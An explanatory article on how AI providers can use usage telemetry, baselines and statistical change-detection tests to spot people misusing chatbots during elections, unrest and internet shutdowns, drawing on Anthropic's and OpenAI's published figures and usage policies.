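# Using query volume and usage data to detect misuse of AI during elections, unrest and crises

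## What AI providers can see and what they count as political misuse

Companies that run AI chatbots, or sell other businesses access to the underlying models, keep records of how people use their services. These records, called usage telemetry, include the times of requests, the accounts that sent them, the volume of traffic, its topics and any safety flags. The records change quickly during an election, a wave of protests or a war. Providers such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, search these records for signs that someone is using a model to deceive voters, pose as an official or track down opponents. This is difficult because ordinary interest in the event changes many of the same measurements.

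In mid-October 2026, for example, before the US midterm elections, Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reported that 0.51% of US conversations on Claude.ai, the company's consumer app, were about elections or voting. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) put the share at more than 5% on Election Day, 3 November. An analyst who saw only that tenfold jump could not tell whether people were looking up their polling place or an influence operation had started, meaning a deceptive attempt to sway politics while hiding who is behind it. By the company's account misuse remained rare, and most of the people asking about the election wanted information. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described one such user, a Democrat in Los Angeles who asked Claude for progressive voter guides and for strategic options in the mayoral primary.

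At least one provider has also replaced some testing before release with monitoring after release. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would stop assessing its models before release for the risk that they could persuade or manipulate people. The company said it would handle that risk through its terms of service and by monitoring how people use the models.

### The records a provider holds

A request to a model on a provider's own servers can leave several kinds of record, which differ in how directly they identify a person or organisation.

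| Record | Example | Does it identify an account? |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 02:14 on polling day | Not alone |
| Account details | Email address, phone number, sign-up date | Yes |
| Payment details | Card, billing country | Yes, and a shared card can link accounts |
| Network address | The IP address of a phone or office | Often, though many people may share one |
| Language | Portuguese | No |
| Topic label | Voter registration | No |
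| Classifier flag | Probable election misinformation | Not alone |
| Full text | The prompts and the answers | Often, because people type names and paste in documents |

Almost no usage data is aggregate when the system first records it. A time or a topic label is normally stored with an account number, and the data becomes aggregate only when someone counts across many accounts and removes the account numbers. The most basic count is query volume, the number of requests or conversations in a period, in total or on one topic. Volume can show that activity changed on a particular night, but an investigator has to go back to the records that identify accounts to find out who was responsible.

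Anthropic's midterm figures are shares, which are easy to confuse with volumes. A topic's share can rise because people ask about it more or because they ask about other topics less, as when office workers are off for a public holiday.

Unlike timestamps, topic labels and flags also depend on how software interprets the text. A classifier is a model that labels a conversation, for example as a likely policy violation. For its research on use, Anthropic has Claude read a sample of conversations and answer a fixed set of questions about each one. Labelling errors make the counts wrong, and they are likely during a new event, when conversations contain names and slogans that are new to the model.

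### How the view changes with the product

A provider can see the most when people use its consumer app, because it runs both the app and the model and so handles the account, the network address and the conversation. Much of what the public knows about political use comes from these apps. The midterm shares above cover only Claude.ai. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), which describes Anthropic's system for summarising and clustering large numbers of conversations, also leaves business and developer traffic out of its usage figures because it focuses on individual use. The omission does not mean that Anthropic leaves those customers unmonitored.

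With a developer interface, or API, a business sends requests from its own software. The provider knows the developer's account and receives the text, but the people typing are the developer's customers, and one account may carry requests from thousands of them. A newspaper's election chatbot and an operation producing fake comments can therefore look alike to the provider, since each appears as a single customer sending many similar requests about the same candidate. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) records that the company stopped requiring developers to register their applications in November 2022 and turned to automated and manual monitoring. Since 20 November 2026 it has required prior approval for platforms that give third parties direct access to its models. OpenAI therefore knows who the approved intermediary is, but not necessarily who the intermediary's users are.

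Some business customers have zero-retention agreements, under which the provider does not normally keep the text after answering the request. A classifier can still check the text as it passes through, but the provider cannot search it later. For example, if investigators learn a week after the vote that a particular phrase marks an operation, they cannot look for it in these customers' earlier conversations.

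Customers can also use a model through another company's cloud. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to them, as it does to people who buy through authorised resellers. But the cloud company manages the customer relationship, and what the model's developer can see depends on the arrangement between the two firms. A developer's policy can therefore cover use that the developer has no way to check.

When someone runs an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer has published, on their own machines, the developer receives no usage records. Users banned from a provider's service can therefore switch to such a model and continue unobserved by the provider. In January 2024 OpenAI barred the start-up Delphi, which had built a chatbot imitating the presidential candidate Dean Phillips for a super PAC, a type of independent campaign fund. According to a short news item, *OpenAI banned a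 political chatbot developer in its first election misinformation action*, the super PAC reportedly planned to try again with an open-source alternative. If it did, OpenAI's usage data would have shown the activity stopping even though it had moved elsewhere.

### What the election rules forbid

When an AI provider records misuse, it means a breach of the provider's own rules. OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid impersonation, election interference and fake grassroots support. Anthropic also specifically bans false information about voting procedures, fake media outlets and networks of supposedly independent websites that hide a common source. OpenAI bans "demobilization", meaning efforts to keep people from voting, and Anthropic bans suppressing turnout through deception or intimidation.

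Providers differ on open campaigning. OpenAI prohibits it, along with lobbying. Its *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines campaigning as producing or distributing campaign messages at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. The ban covers campaign emails, texts and robocalls. It also covers messages tailored to segments of the electorate, even if a person reviews each one before it goes out, and using the model to decide which voter should get which message. A campaign may still use ChatGPT to write internal memos, summarise polling or draft a speech that a person will deliver. The rule applies to every user, including a volunteer with no official role.

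Before the 2024 US election, Anthropic banned using Claude to promote a candidate, party or issue, or to solicit votes or donations (Anthropic, 2024). The company later concluded that this also blocked policy research, civic education and political writing, and it narrowed the ban to uses that deceive, disrupt democratic processes or target voters (*Usage policy update*, 2025). By April 2026, it was counting requests to create campaign content as legitimate in its safety tests (*An update on our election safeguards*, 2026).

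Anthropic revised its policy again in the autumn. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) gathered scattered rules on fake accounts and fabricated news sites into one section on deceptive campaigns, political or commercial, after the company had found state media outlets, propaganda offices and commercial firms using Claude to run networks of these accounts and sites. Rijo (2026) compared the old and new texts in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* and found that the new one dropped the explicit ban on personalised vote targeting. The new version took effect on 12 November, nine days after the midterms, so the explicit ban still applied on Election Day.

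These differences mean that companies' counts of election violations aren't directly comparable. If a campaign generates 5,000 letters to voters, signs them with its own name, discloses that AI wrote them and keeps to the facts, it violates ChatGPT's rules but probably not Claude's current ones. A fall in one company's count between 2024 and 2026 may also be partly due to the company having prohibited fewer uses by 2026.

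Anthropic also needs less proof to act than it once did. As Rijo points out, it used to reserve the right to act if it learned that a customer had broken the rules, and now it may act if it suspects a violation. It has added warnings and usage limits to its possible responses. Acting on suspicion lets the company move faster in the last days of a campaign, when proof may not come until after the vote, but it also makes it easier to penalise a legitimate user by mistake.

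### Misuse during unrest

Protests, riots and coups bring different harms. Someone may try to use AI to identify people in a photograph of a crowd, work out who runs an anonymous protest account, or compile a file on an organiser's movements and friends. Anthropic forbids facial recognition, tracking people without their consent, and unmasking anonymous people in order to harass or surveil them. It also forbids identifying content for a government to censor. OpenAI bans real-time biometric identification in public spaces and face databases built without the subjects' consent. Both companies prohibit promoting violence.

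Much of this misuse would barely affect query volume. Flooding a comment section takes a lot of text, but a single successful request may be enough to expose a protester. The wording of a request may not reveal its purpose either. A police informer and a worried sister could ask the same question about a man in a video, and a reporter verifying the footage might ask a similar one. Anthropic exempts journalism from its surveillance rules unless the work serves a forbidden purpose, so a reviewer has to judge purpose, often from a few lines of text.

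Whether a use counts as misuse also depends on who the user is. Anthropic may tailor its restrictions by contract for some government customers, and OpenAI can approve national security and law enforcement uses case by case. An analyst who finds a police force processing protest footage would need to know what the force's contract allows before calling the activity misuse.

### Scheduled and unscheduled events

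Providers can prepare for an ordinary election because they know its date. Anthropic tested its models in the spring on 600 election prompts, half of them harmful and half legitimate, and then measured political use in the weeks before the midterms. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes advance arrangements for the United States and Brazil, including live vote counts from the Associated Press.

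A provider can do none of this for a coup, a riot or the outbreak of war. It may have little past traffic from the country and few staff who read its languages, and it learns of the event at about the same time as its users. A snap election has a public date, but the provider may get only a few weeks' notice, which is little time to learn what normal political use looks like there.

### Baseline, anomaly and precision

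The terms for judging a sudden rise come from statistics. For example, a supermarket with a security gate at its exit expects about 1,000 customers on a normal Tuesday. This is its baseline, the level expected for that hour, day and place if nothing unusual is happening. One Tuesday, 3,000 customers come because of a storm warning, which has nothing to do with theft. The crowd is an anomaly, a departure from the baseline larger than chance would usually produce.

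Suppose five of the 1,000 customers on the normal Tuesday are shoplifting. The base rate of theft, meaning the share of all customers who are stealing, is 0.5%. The gate beeps at four of the five thieves, but it also gives false alarms for 20 honest customers whose tags the cashier forgot to remove. Precision, the share of alerts that are correct, is therefore four in 24, or about 17%. On the day of the storm, the same five thieves are among 3,000 customers. The gate works as before, but it now beeps at about 60 honest customers, so precision drops to four in 64, or about 6%.

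In its October sample of 250,000 conversations, Anthropic found that requests breaking its election rules made up about 0.002%, or one in 50,000. If that share refers to the whole sample, it rests on about five conversations, and the true rate could plausibly be half or twice as high. If all the violations were among the 0.51% of conversations about elections or voting, the rate within that group was about one in 250. Because the method labels conversations one at a time, it would tend to miss an operation that spread its work over many chats that each looked harmless alone.

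## How elections and crises change ordinary use

To estimate normal use on a Tuesday, an AI provider has to do more than average past Tuesdays. It also has to correct for its users' many time zones, any rapid growth in their numbers and changes to the product. If it leaves any of these out of the baseline, it may mistake ordinary use for an anomaly or miss a real one.

### Building a baseline

Much of the change in what people ask AI comes from the time of day and the day of the week. Anthropic's June Economic Index report (2026) found that Claude users ask for the news at 7 a.m. local time and request recipes 2.3 times as often at 6 p.m. as on average. Personal matters make up about 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. Microsoft's Copilot has a similar weekly pattern. *It's About Time* (Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study of 37.5 million Copilot conversations,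 found that programming was more common than games on weekdays and less common at weekends. If protests break out on a Saturday, an analyst who compares that day with the Friday before will mistake ordinary weekend changes for effects of the protests.

The simplest correction is to compare each hour with the same hour in earlier weeks, such as 9 p.m. on a Saturday with 9 p.m. on earlier Saturdays. The provider can keep 168 expected values for each country, one for each hour of the week. It needs separate values for each country because habits differ. Anthropic found, for instance, that the weekend shift towards personal topics was largest in high-income countries.

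The effects of seasons and new users are harder to separate. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, the coursework share of Claude.ai conversations fell from 19% to 12% by February 2026. It fell by 12 percentage points in countries where students were on a break, but also by 5 points where schools were in session, so holidays can explain only part of the drop. In the same period, a Super Bowl advertising campaign by Anthropic brought in many first-time users, and the share of personal conversations rose from 35% to 42%. Anthropic (2026) noted in its March report that the sample week, 5 to 12 February, also coincided with the release of a new model, Claude Opus 4.6. A single week of data can't show how much the holidays, the new users and the new model each contributed.

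A provider that has estimated these effects can multiply its average volume by each of them to predict normal volume. Suppose a country averages 10,000 conversations an hour. Volume on Tuesday evenings is 1.4 times the average, the summer holidays cut use by 10%, and the number of users has grown by 10% since the provider calculated the average. The expected volume for an hour on a Tuesday evening in August is 10,000 × 1.4 × 0.9 × 1.1, or 13,860 conversations. If 0.5% of conversations are normally about elections, the provider should expect about 69 of them in that hour. If it used the plain average, it would expect 50, and an ordinary evening would look almost 40% too busy. Statistical tests can help the provider decide how far above 69 the count must be to justify an alarm.

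Correcting for growth by continually updating the baseline can hide an influence operation that adds a little traffic each week, because the operation's traffic becomes part of the baseline. To guard against this, the provider can also compare current use with a fixed period from several months earlier, although the product and its user base will have changed since then.

Small samples limit how detailed a baseline can be. Anthropic's pre-election sample of 250,000 US conversations over a week averages about 1,500 an hour, of which only seven or eight would have been about elections, too few to establish what is normal in Ohio at 9 p.m. The company's Economic Index also relied on seven-day samples until the June report, for which Anthropic sampled conversations continuously and could track use by the hour.

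### Counts and shares

Growth and product launches are the main reason to track a topic's share of conversations as well as its raw count. Suppose a provider handles 100,000 conversations a day in a country, 500 of them about an election, and then releases a popular new model that doubles traffic. If the new users have the same interests as the old ones, election conversations also double, to 1,000, but their share stays at 0.5%. An alarm based on the raw count would go off even though the increase had no political cause.

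A public holiday distorts the share instead. If 30,000 work conversations disappear and the 500 election conversations continue, the election share rises from 0.5% to 0.71%. New users may also have different interests from existing ones, as they seem to have had in February. An operation that uses the developer interface changes neither the count nor the share if the provider counts only its consumer app.

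Published research on AI use often gives only shares or rankings. Costa-Gomes and colleagues sampled about 144,000 Copilot conversations a day from January to September 2025. Because the sample size hardly varied from day to day, it can't show whether total use was growing. They also ranked topics instead of giving percentages. A topic that climbs from tenth place to fifth may have grown, or the five it passed may have shrunk, and the ranking doesn't show by how much. To judge a sudden rise, a provider needs the total volume, the topic's count and its share.

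### What the May primaries changed

Another way to measure the effect of an election is to compare places that are voting with places that are not. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, an analysis from the newsletter Free Systems, did this with Anthropic's public data for April and May 2026. Eleven states held congressional primaries in May, and eight of them had enough political conversations for Anthropic to publish figures for both months. In those eight, politics rose from about 0.4% of conversations to 0.5%, while in 22 states with later primaries it barely changed. Subtracting one change from the other removes the effect of anything that influenced the whole country, such as a new model or a national scandal. The analysis estimated that a primary raised the share of conversations about politics by about 0.1 percentage points, or 20%.

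Eight states is a small group, so the rise could have been due to chance. In a check that repeated the comparison for 210 topics, only two rose more in the primary states than politics did. Conversations about geopolitics, personal finance and news writing showed no similar increase.

A provider could run this comparison during a campaign, using states or countries without an election to estimate what usage would have been without one. It would work well for measuring ordinary interest but poorly for detecting foreign operations, because the figures record where the user is. A team in another country writing posts for voters in Oregon would leave Oregon's numbers unchanged.

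The primaries also show how easily a baseline can include the run-up to a vote. Google searches for "primary election" had already risen considerably in the eight states in April, the month used as the "before" period. If questions to Claude followed the same pattern, the true effect was larger than 20%.

Monthly averages also hide short peaks. According to the Free Systems analysis, taxes made up 0.34% of Claude conversations in April, less than two and a half times the May share of 0.14%. In Anthropic's daily data, however, tax topics were eight times as common on 14 April as on an average day in May, stayed about as high on the 15th, when US returns were due, and dropped sharply on the 16th. Since a deadline can cause such a steep rise in a harmless topic, an equally steep rise before a vote is weak evidence of misuse.

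### Claude during the 2026 midterms

Anthropic's pre-election figures came from a random sample of US consumer conversations on Claude.ai between 21 and 27 September, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Will Add State-Based Voting Answers and Official Results* (2026). That was about six weeks before the vote. Claude labelled the conversations through a tool called Anthropic Insights. The shares correspond to these approximate numbers of conversations:

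| What the conversation involved | Share of the sample | Number out of 250,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Politics, public policy or social issues | 5.75% | 14,375 |
| Elections or voting specifically | 0.51% | 1,275 |
| A request for advice on whom or what to vote for | 0.01% | 25 |
| A breach of Anthropic's election rules | 0.002% | 5 |

Chance has little effect on the first two figures. Another random sample of the same size would probably have put elections between 0.48% and 0.54%. The last two figures are much less certain. EconoTimes reported that 0.01% was the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably consistent with the sample, so the number of requests for voting advice was probably closer to 15 than 25. If the 0.002% is an upper limit of the same kind, Anthropic may have found only one violation. Anthropic reported that three outside research groups that tried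 the same tool in the spring also analysed roughly 250,000 conversations each, so the number may just be a convenient size for a study. A sample of that size is enough to measure common topics, but finding 100 violations at a rate of 0.002% would take about five million conversations.

Anthropic found that about 10% of US Claude.ai conversations on Election Day touched on politics. That share had not quite doubled since September, while the share about elections had grown about tenfold, to more than 5%. Assuming Anthropic defined both categories the same way each time, political conversations that were not about elections made up 5.24% of the total in September and at most about 5% on Election Day, so nearly all the additional political use was about the election.

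People were much more likely to ask Claude to help them decide how to vote in judicial races and ballot measures, which get less press coverage, than in other contests. A monitoring team should therefore expect requests for voting advice to rise near an election, especially about obscure contests, even if no campaign has organised them.

Part of the tenfold increase may have come from changes to the product. In October Anthropic was preparing to add state-specific answers about polling places and identification rules, along with official election-night results. People who learn that an app can answer such questions are more likely to ask them there. The comparison is also between a single Tuesday and the average of a whole week. A stricter baseline would use earlier Tuesdays with the same features available, but no such days exist for a new feature.

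Anthropic looks for violations using classifiers that flag possible breaches and a threat intelligence team that investigates coordinated abuse, rather than relying on samples like the September one. Topic volume would be a poor substitute for these methods on Election Day. Suppose Claude.ai had a million US conversations a day, and an influence operation added 500 about the election. In September, that would have increased election conversations by about 10%, which an analyst might notice. On Election Day, when there were more than 50,000 such conversations, it would have added 1% or less.

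A survey provides a check from outside the company, though it counts people rather than conversations. Pew Research Center's *How Americans Followed the 2026 Midterm Results* (2026) found that 8% of US adults used chatbots for election information, and most of them had asked about candidates or issues. Pew's figure covers all chatbots and includes people who asked only once, while Anthropic counted conversations on one chatbot, so a person who asked ten questions in ten chats counts ten times in its data.

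### Why the 2024 figures are not comparable

Claude became available to the public the year before the 2024 presidential election. Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024) put election-related activity at less than 0.5% of use over the year and just over 1% in the weeks before that vote. The difference between that 1% and the 5% on Election Day 2026 does not establish that interest grew fivefold, because the 2024 figures cover all of Anthropic's products and the 2026 figures cover only US conversations in the consumer app. The 2024 figures therefore include developer traffic, where a business sending thousands of requests about invoices or software would lower the election share. The 1% is also an average over several weeks, while the 5% is for the busiest day.

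The method changed too. In 2024 Anthropic used Clio to group conversations by subject, and its chart of the rise in the week of 2 to 8 November covered US users on the Free and Pro plans. In about two thirds of the election conversations, users asked Claude to explain or analyse politics, policies or voting data. The 2026 study used questions that Anthropic had written in advance. A conversation about a governor's school policy, for example, might fall inside the election category under only one of the two methods.

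The definition of political use can alone change its measured share tenfold. The Free Systems analysis found that politics made up about 0.5% of US Claude conversations in spring 2026, and Anthropic reported 5.75% in September. The smaller figure covers conversations whose main subject was "politics and public record", while the larger includes any conversation that touched on politics, policy or social issues. Free Systems also predicted that politics would reach about 0.7% of use around the midterms. The 10% share on Election Day doesn't refute that forecast, which used the narrower definition and monthly data.

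Anthropic's misuse figures for 2024 and 2026 are hard to compare because they count different things. In 2024 it reported about 100 election-related enforcement actions worldwide, which included warnings and some bans for repeat violators. In 2026 it reported the share of sampled conversations that involved misuse. One account can produce many violating conversations and receive a single warning, so the two measures can differ widely. Most of the 2024 violations also involved political campaigning, some of which Anthropic's current rules allow.

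### OpenAI's counts

OpenAI (2024) published three raw counts for the 2024 election. In the month before the vote, about one million ChatGPT responses directed people to CanIVote.org, a site run by state election officials. On Election Day and the day after, about two million responses directed people to news organisations for the results. In the month before Election Day, ChatGPT also refused more than 250,000 requests for images of Donald Trump, Kamala Harris and three other politicians.

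Voting referrals averaged about 33,000 a day before the election, and results messages averaged about a million a day once voting began. The two messages answered different questions, so the thirtyfold difference doesn't measure growth in one activity, but it does show why a provider needs baselines for narrow topics. Interest moves within days from how to vote to who won, and a single baseline for "the election" would combine the two.

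Nobody outside OpenAI can calculate what share of ChatGPT responses these counts represent without knowing the total. The image refusals don't measure misuse, because ChatGPT refused to create images of real people whatever the purpose. The count would include even a request for a birthday card with Joe Biden on it. WPXI's *Election 2026* (2026) reported that OpenAI opened an Election Operations Center for the 2026 midterms, but OpenAI's account of its safeguards that year, updated two weeks before the vote, includes no usage counts.

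### Events without a date

A provider facing a coup or a sudden war has no earlier primary or comparable deadline to learn from. It can still check whether people outside its service are reacting the same way as its users. Google Trends shows the relative popularity of search terms by place and time, and Wikipedia publishes how often people view each article. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, charts internet use by country on its public Radar site.

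Suppose questions to an AI service about a defence minister triple in an hour. If searches for his name and views of his Wikipedia article rise at the same time in the same country, he has probably been in the news. If neither has risen, an investigator has more reason to look at the accounts asking about him. This comparison can miss a competent influence operation, which will often wait for the news and write about whatever the public is already discussing.

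Outdated training data can also make query volume harder to interpret. When France called snap parliamentary elections in the summer of 2024, Claude's training data ended in April, and the model couldn't give accurate information about when people would vote. Anthropic responded by telling users more clearly when the training data ended. People who get a confused answer may rephrase the question and send it again, which raises query volume even if no more people are interested.

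Virtual private networks (VPNs) can distort usage figures by country. A VPN sends a person's traffic through another server, which can make a user in one country appear to be in another. Demand for VPNs tends to rise when a government blocks social media or news sites. A provider that locates users by network address may then record falling use in the country in crisis and an unexplained rise in, for example, the Netherlands. The language of the conversations can reveal that the added use comes from the country in crisis, unless the users write in English.

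### When the signal is a fall

A provider should watch for falls in usage as well as rises, because an internet shutdown can cut off its users. Tanzania held a general election on 29 October 2025, protests broke out, and the authorities cut internet access nationwide. Connections began to return about five days later.

Suppose an AI provider normally received 2,000 conversations from Tanzania between 3 p.m. and 4 p.m. on a Wednesday, 40 of them political, but received only 100 during the shutdown, 20 of them political. These invented numbers show how shares, usually the preferred measure, can mislead. The political share rose from 2% to 20%, which looks like a surge of interest, yet the number of political conversations halved. The important change was the 95% fall in total volume. The few people still online, perhaps through satellite links or foreign phone contracts, were probably also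 very unlike the usual users. They might have included journalists, diplomats and staff of international companies, who would talk about the crisis more than most people.

The provider would next need to find the cause of the drop. If its own servers had failed, use would probably have dropped in other countries too. If the government had blocked only the chatbot, Tanzania's overall traffic on Cloudflare Radar would have stayed near normal, and some users would have used VPNs that made them appear to be in other countries. In a full shutdown, chatbot use and national traffic drop together, and few users appear to be elsewhere because a VPN needs a working connection.

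A shutdown can also expose accounts that falsely pose as local people. If a group of accounts had been writing posts in the name of ordinary Tanzanian voters and continued at its usual pace while the country was offline, the people running it may have been outside Tanzania. That wouldn't prove they were impersonating voters, since Tanzanians living abroad also had good reason to write about the election.

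The provider should then leave the shutdown out of its baseline. If it averaged three normal Wednesdays of 2,000 conversations each with the shutdown Wednesday of 100, it would expect 1,525 the following Wednesday, and a normal day's use would be 31% above that. Use might also run above normal for a few days after the shutdown as people caught up on what they had missed, so the provider should treat the first alerts in that period with particular caution.

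## Statistical tests for an unexpected rise

A baseline is the count a provider should expect, such as the 69 election conversations calculated above for one hour on an August evening. Actual counts vary, so the provider also needs a rule for how far above the baseline a count must rise before someone investigates. Most of these rules come from factories and public health offices, where staff have long used counts to detect faults and epidemics. Some are designed to detect a single extreme count and others a small excess that lasts.

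### One extreme count

The simplest test measures the gap between the observed and expected counts in standard deviations, a standard deviation being the typical size of chance variation:

z = (observed count − expected count) / standard deviation

If conversations arrive independently of one another, the number per hour follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of the expected count. If 69 conversations are expected in an hour, the standard deviation is about 8.3, so a count of 94 is about 3 standard deviations above the expected count (z = 3). A common rule is to raise an alarm when z exceeds 3, which would happen by chance about once in 740 hours under a normal distribution. The test suits sudden, large rises, such as one caused by an operation that generates hundreds of posts in one evening.

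But requests to AI models often don't arrive independently. *ServeGen* (2025), a study of production traffic, found that they tend to come in bursts and that Poisson models often fit them poorly. *FineServe* (2026) also found bursts in global traffic, and needed a negative binomial distribution, which allows more variation than the Poisson, to reproduce them at the scale of milliseconds. If the standard deviation of an hourly count is 16.6, twice the Poisson value, the alarm limit should be 119. A provider that kept the limit at 94 would get a false alarm in about one hour in 15.

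When a crisis breaks out in a country with little past traffic, the provider may have only a few days of data. EARS, a method from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, is suited to this situation. It calculates the mean and standard deviation of the previous seven days' counts and raises an alarm if today's count is more than three standard deviations above the mean. *Prospective Detection of Outbreaks* (Allévius and Höhle, 2017) points out that seven days give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. Even with normally distributed counts, the false-alarm rate is therefore about 1.55% instead of the 0.13% that the three-standard-deviation rule suggests.

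### Small rises that last

An operation that adds 15 conversations a day to a topic that normally gets 100 may never produce an extreme day. To detect it, the provider has to combine evidence from several days. One way is an exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA:

E_t = λx_t + (1 − λ)E_(t−1)

Here x_t is today's count and λ is the weight it receives. With λ = 0.2, today counts for 20% of the average, yesterday for 16% and the day before for 12.8%. Averaging cancels much of the random variation, so the alarm limit can be much closer to the baseline. With the settings in the textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, the limit levels off at about one standard deviation above the expected count.

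CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up the excess instead:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + z_t − k), with an alarm when S_t > h

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) test keeps a running total based on z, the number of standard deviations by which a day's query volume differs from its expected level. Each day the provider adds the new z and subtracts a small allowance, k, which pulls the total towards zero in normal conditions. The provider resets any negative total to zero so that a quiet month can't offset a later rise. The best k is half the size of the rise the provider wants to detect, measured in standard deviations. An alarm is raised when the total exceeds a threshold, h. A higher h gives fewer false alarms but slower detection.

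In the made-up series below, a topic normally gets 100 conversations a day with a standard deviation of 10. An operation starts on day 5. The settings are k = 0.5 and h = 5.

| Day | Conversations | z | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 104 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 93 | −0.7 | 0 |
| 3 | 108 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 98 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 5 | 118 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 109 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| 7 | 121 | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| 8 | 112 | 1.2 | 4.0 |
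| 9 | 125 | 2.5 | 6.0 (alarm) |

No day reached 130, so the single-count rule would not have raised an alarm. CUSUM raised one on day 9, and an EWMA with λ = 0.2 would have done so on the same day. The CUSUM total was last at zero on day 4, which suggests that the change began on day 5. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, gives this as the standard way to estimate when a change began. An investigator could use the date to decide which accounts to examine first.

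The textbook chapter compares how long the three tests take on average to raise an alarm. The figures count observations, which could be hours or days, for tests that watch for both rises and falls:

| Lasting change, in standard deviations | Single count | CUSUM | EWMA (λ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 | 40 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
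| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

CUSUM and EWMA detect small changes much sooner than the single-count test, which is slightly faster for very large ones, so factories often run a single-count chart and a CUSUM together. In an election, the unit of time also matters, because collecting ten hourly observations takes less than half a day, while collecting ten daily ones may take until after the vote.

These averages assume that each observation is independent of the last. Usage counts rarely are, because one busy hour tends to follow another. Bourazas shows that with a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring observations, a CUSUM designed to give a false alarm every 200 observations gives one every 38. The usual remedy is to predict each count partly from the previous ones and apply CUSUM to the prediction errors.

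### Bursts and change points

Kleinberg (2002), in *Bursty and Hierarchical Structure in Streams*, used the gaps between messages instead of counts. He wanted a better way to organise his own e-mail. In the simplest form of his model, a stream is always in one of two states, normal or burst, and messages arrive faster in a burst. The method assigns each gap to a state so as to minimise a total cost:

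cost = charges for changing state + the sum of (αx − ln α) over all gaps

In this formula, x is the length of a gap and α is the arrival rate in the chosen state. The first part of the cost prevents the method from calling every pair of close messages a burst. The second part is low when the rate fits the gaps.

For example, suppose a topic gets 168 requests in a week, an average of one an hour, and requests come three times as fast in a burst. The penalty for a ten-minute gap between requests is then about 0.77 lower in the burst state than in the normal state. Kleinberg's default penalty for entering a burst is the natural logarithm of the number of gaps, here about 5.1, so it takes seven ten-minute gaps in a row to justify entering a burst. Any gap longer than about 33 minutes counts against the burst.

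Kleinberg's full model has many levels, each representing a higher query rate than the last, so a long burst about a debate can contain a shorter one about a single false claim. But the model measures bursts against the average rate for the whole period, so without a correction for time of day, it may classify ordinary evening traffic as a burst.

Change-point detection looks for when a series began to behave differently. Some methods, including PELT, work on a completed record. *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost* (2011) introduced PELT, which divides the record into segments, measures how poorly each segment's data fit a single pattern, and adds a fixed penalty for every division. It chooses the divisions with the lowest total. With a low penalty, it finds small changes but also splits the series at random fluctuations. An investigator could use it after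 a vote to estimate when a group of accounts changed its behaviour.

Other methods work as data arrive. After each new count, the method in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (2007) calculates how likely it is that the last change happened one day ago, two days ago and so on. If a war begins and political use stays high for months, this can help a provider recognise the new normal level and start a new baseline instead of getting an alarm every hour. Like any updated baseline, the new one may treat a long-running operation's queries as normal.

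### The Farrington method

European public health agencies often use the Farrington method, which builds the seasonal baseline and the alarm limit together. To judge one week's count, it collects the counts for the same week and its neighbours in several earlier years and fits a trend to them:

log(expected count) = β₀ + β₁ × time, with variance = φ × expected count

The factor φ allows for more variation than the Poisson distribution does. The method then gives less weight to weeks that look like past outbreaks, fits the trend again and calculates an upper limit for the current week. In an example from Allévius and Höhle, the limit for a type of meningococcal disease in Germany in January 2008 was about 21 cases. Doctors had reported 13, so the method raised no alarm.

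Reducing the weight of past outbreaks would help an AI provider whose records include an earlier operation. But the method needs several comparable years, and chatbots have existed for only a few, in which their features and users have changed a lot. It suits topics with a regular yearly pattern, such as tax returns, better than elections. *Monitoring Count Time Series in R* (2014) notes that, like the single-count test, the method considers only the current period and doesn't accumulate evidence.

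Even in its original field the method needs many people to check its results. Germany's public health institute, the RKI, uses an improved version, and according to *Supervised learning improves disease outbreak detection* (2019) it still produces many false alarms that epidemiologists have to investigate.

AI providers could also copy a method that epidemiologists developed for testing alarms. In *Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for the Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks*, Enki, Garthwaite and colleagues (2016) took twenty years of weekly counts for more than 2,000 diseases from England and Wales. They separated the outbreaks from the background, moved one of the two series forward by a year and recombined them. This produced realistic data in which they knew when every outbreak occurred. A provider could insert traffic from a confirmed operation into data from a different election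 period and measure how long each test took to detect it.

### More than the news explains

All these tests can go off because of a scandal or a debate. A control series, meaning a second measurement that responds to the news but not to misuse of the service, can reduce such alarms. The last section described a simple check against Google searches and Wikipedia views. A provider can go further by estimating how much extra use a given rise in searches normally brings:

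expected count = baseline × (search interest / normal search interest)^β

Suppose a provider normally gets 1,000 questions a day about a candidate. On past days when searches for her name doubled, questions rose by 60%, which gives a β of about 0.68. Today searches have tripled, so the provider should expect about 2,110 questions. If such predictions are usually within about 10% of the true number, the news alone could explain 2,200 questions. A count of 3,000 would be about 890 above the prediction, or more than four standard deviations. An alarm at that level would mean that use had risen by more than the news explains.

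The control can also come from inside the service. A new model or an outage affects the number of questions about football results, but a candidate's speech does not, so these questions can help separate changes in the product from changes in politics. Public health offices face a similar problem. Allévius and Höhle note that reported cases may rise simply because doctors are testing more people.

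A control series fails when an operation follows the news closely, and also when the operation itself creates news. If a fabricated video of the candidate spreads widely, people search for it, and the formula raises the expected count in response. The test is then less likely to flag the misuse.

A new feature can also change the relationship. After a chatbot adds official election results, for example, an estimate of β from earlier months may be too low. Election night is especially difficult because public interest may be far outside the range of the data used to estimate β. To guard against a similar problem, the Farrington method drops the trend if the trend would predict a count higher than any in the historical data. A provider could switch off its control series in the same way, but would then lose the correction when the provider most needs it.

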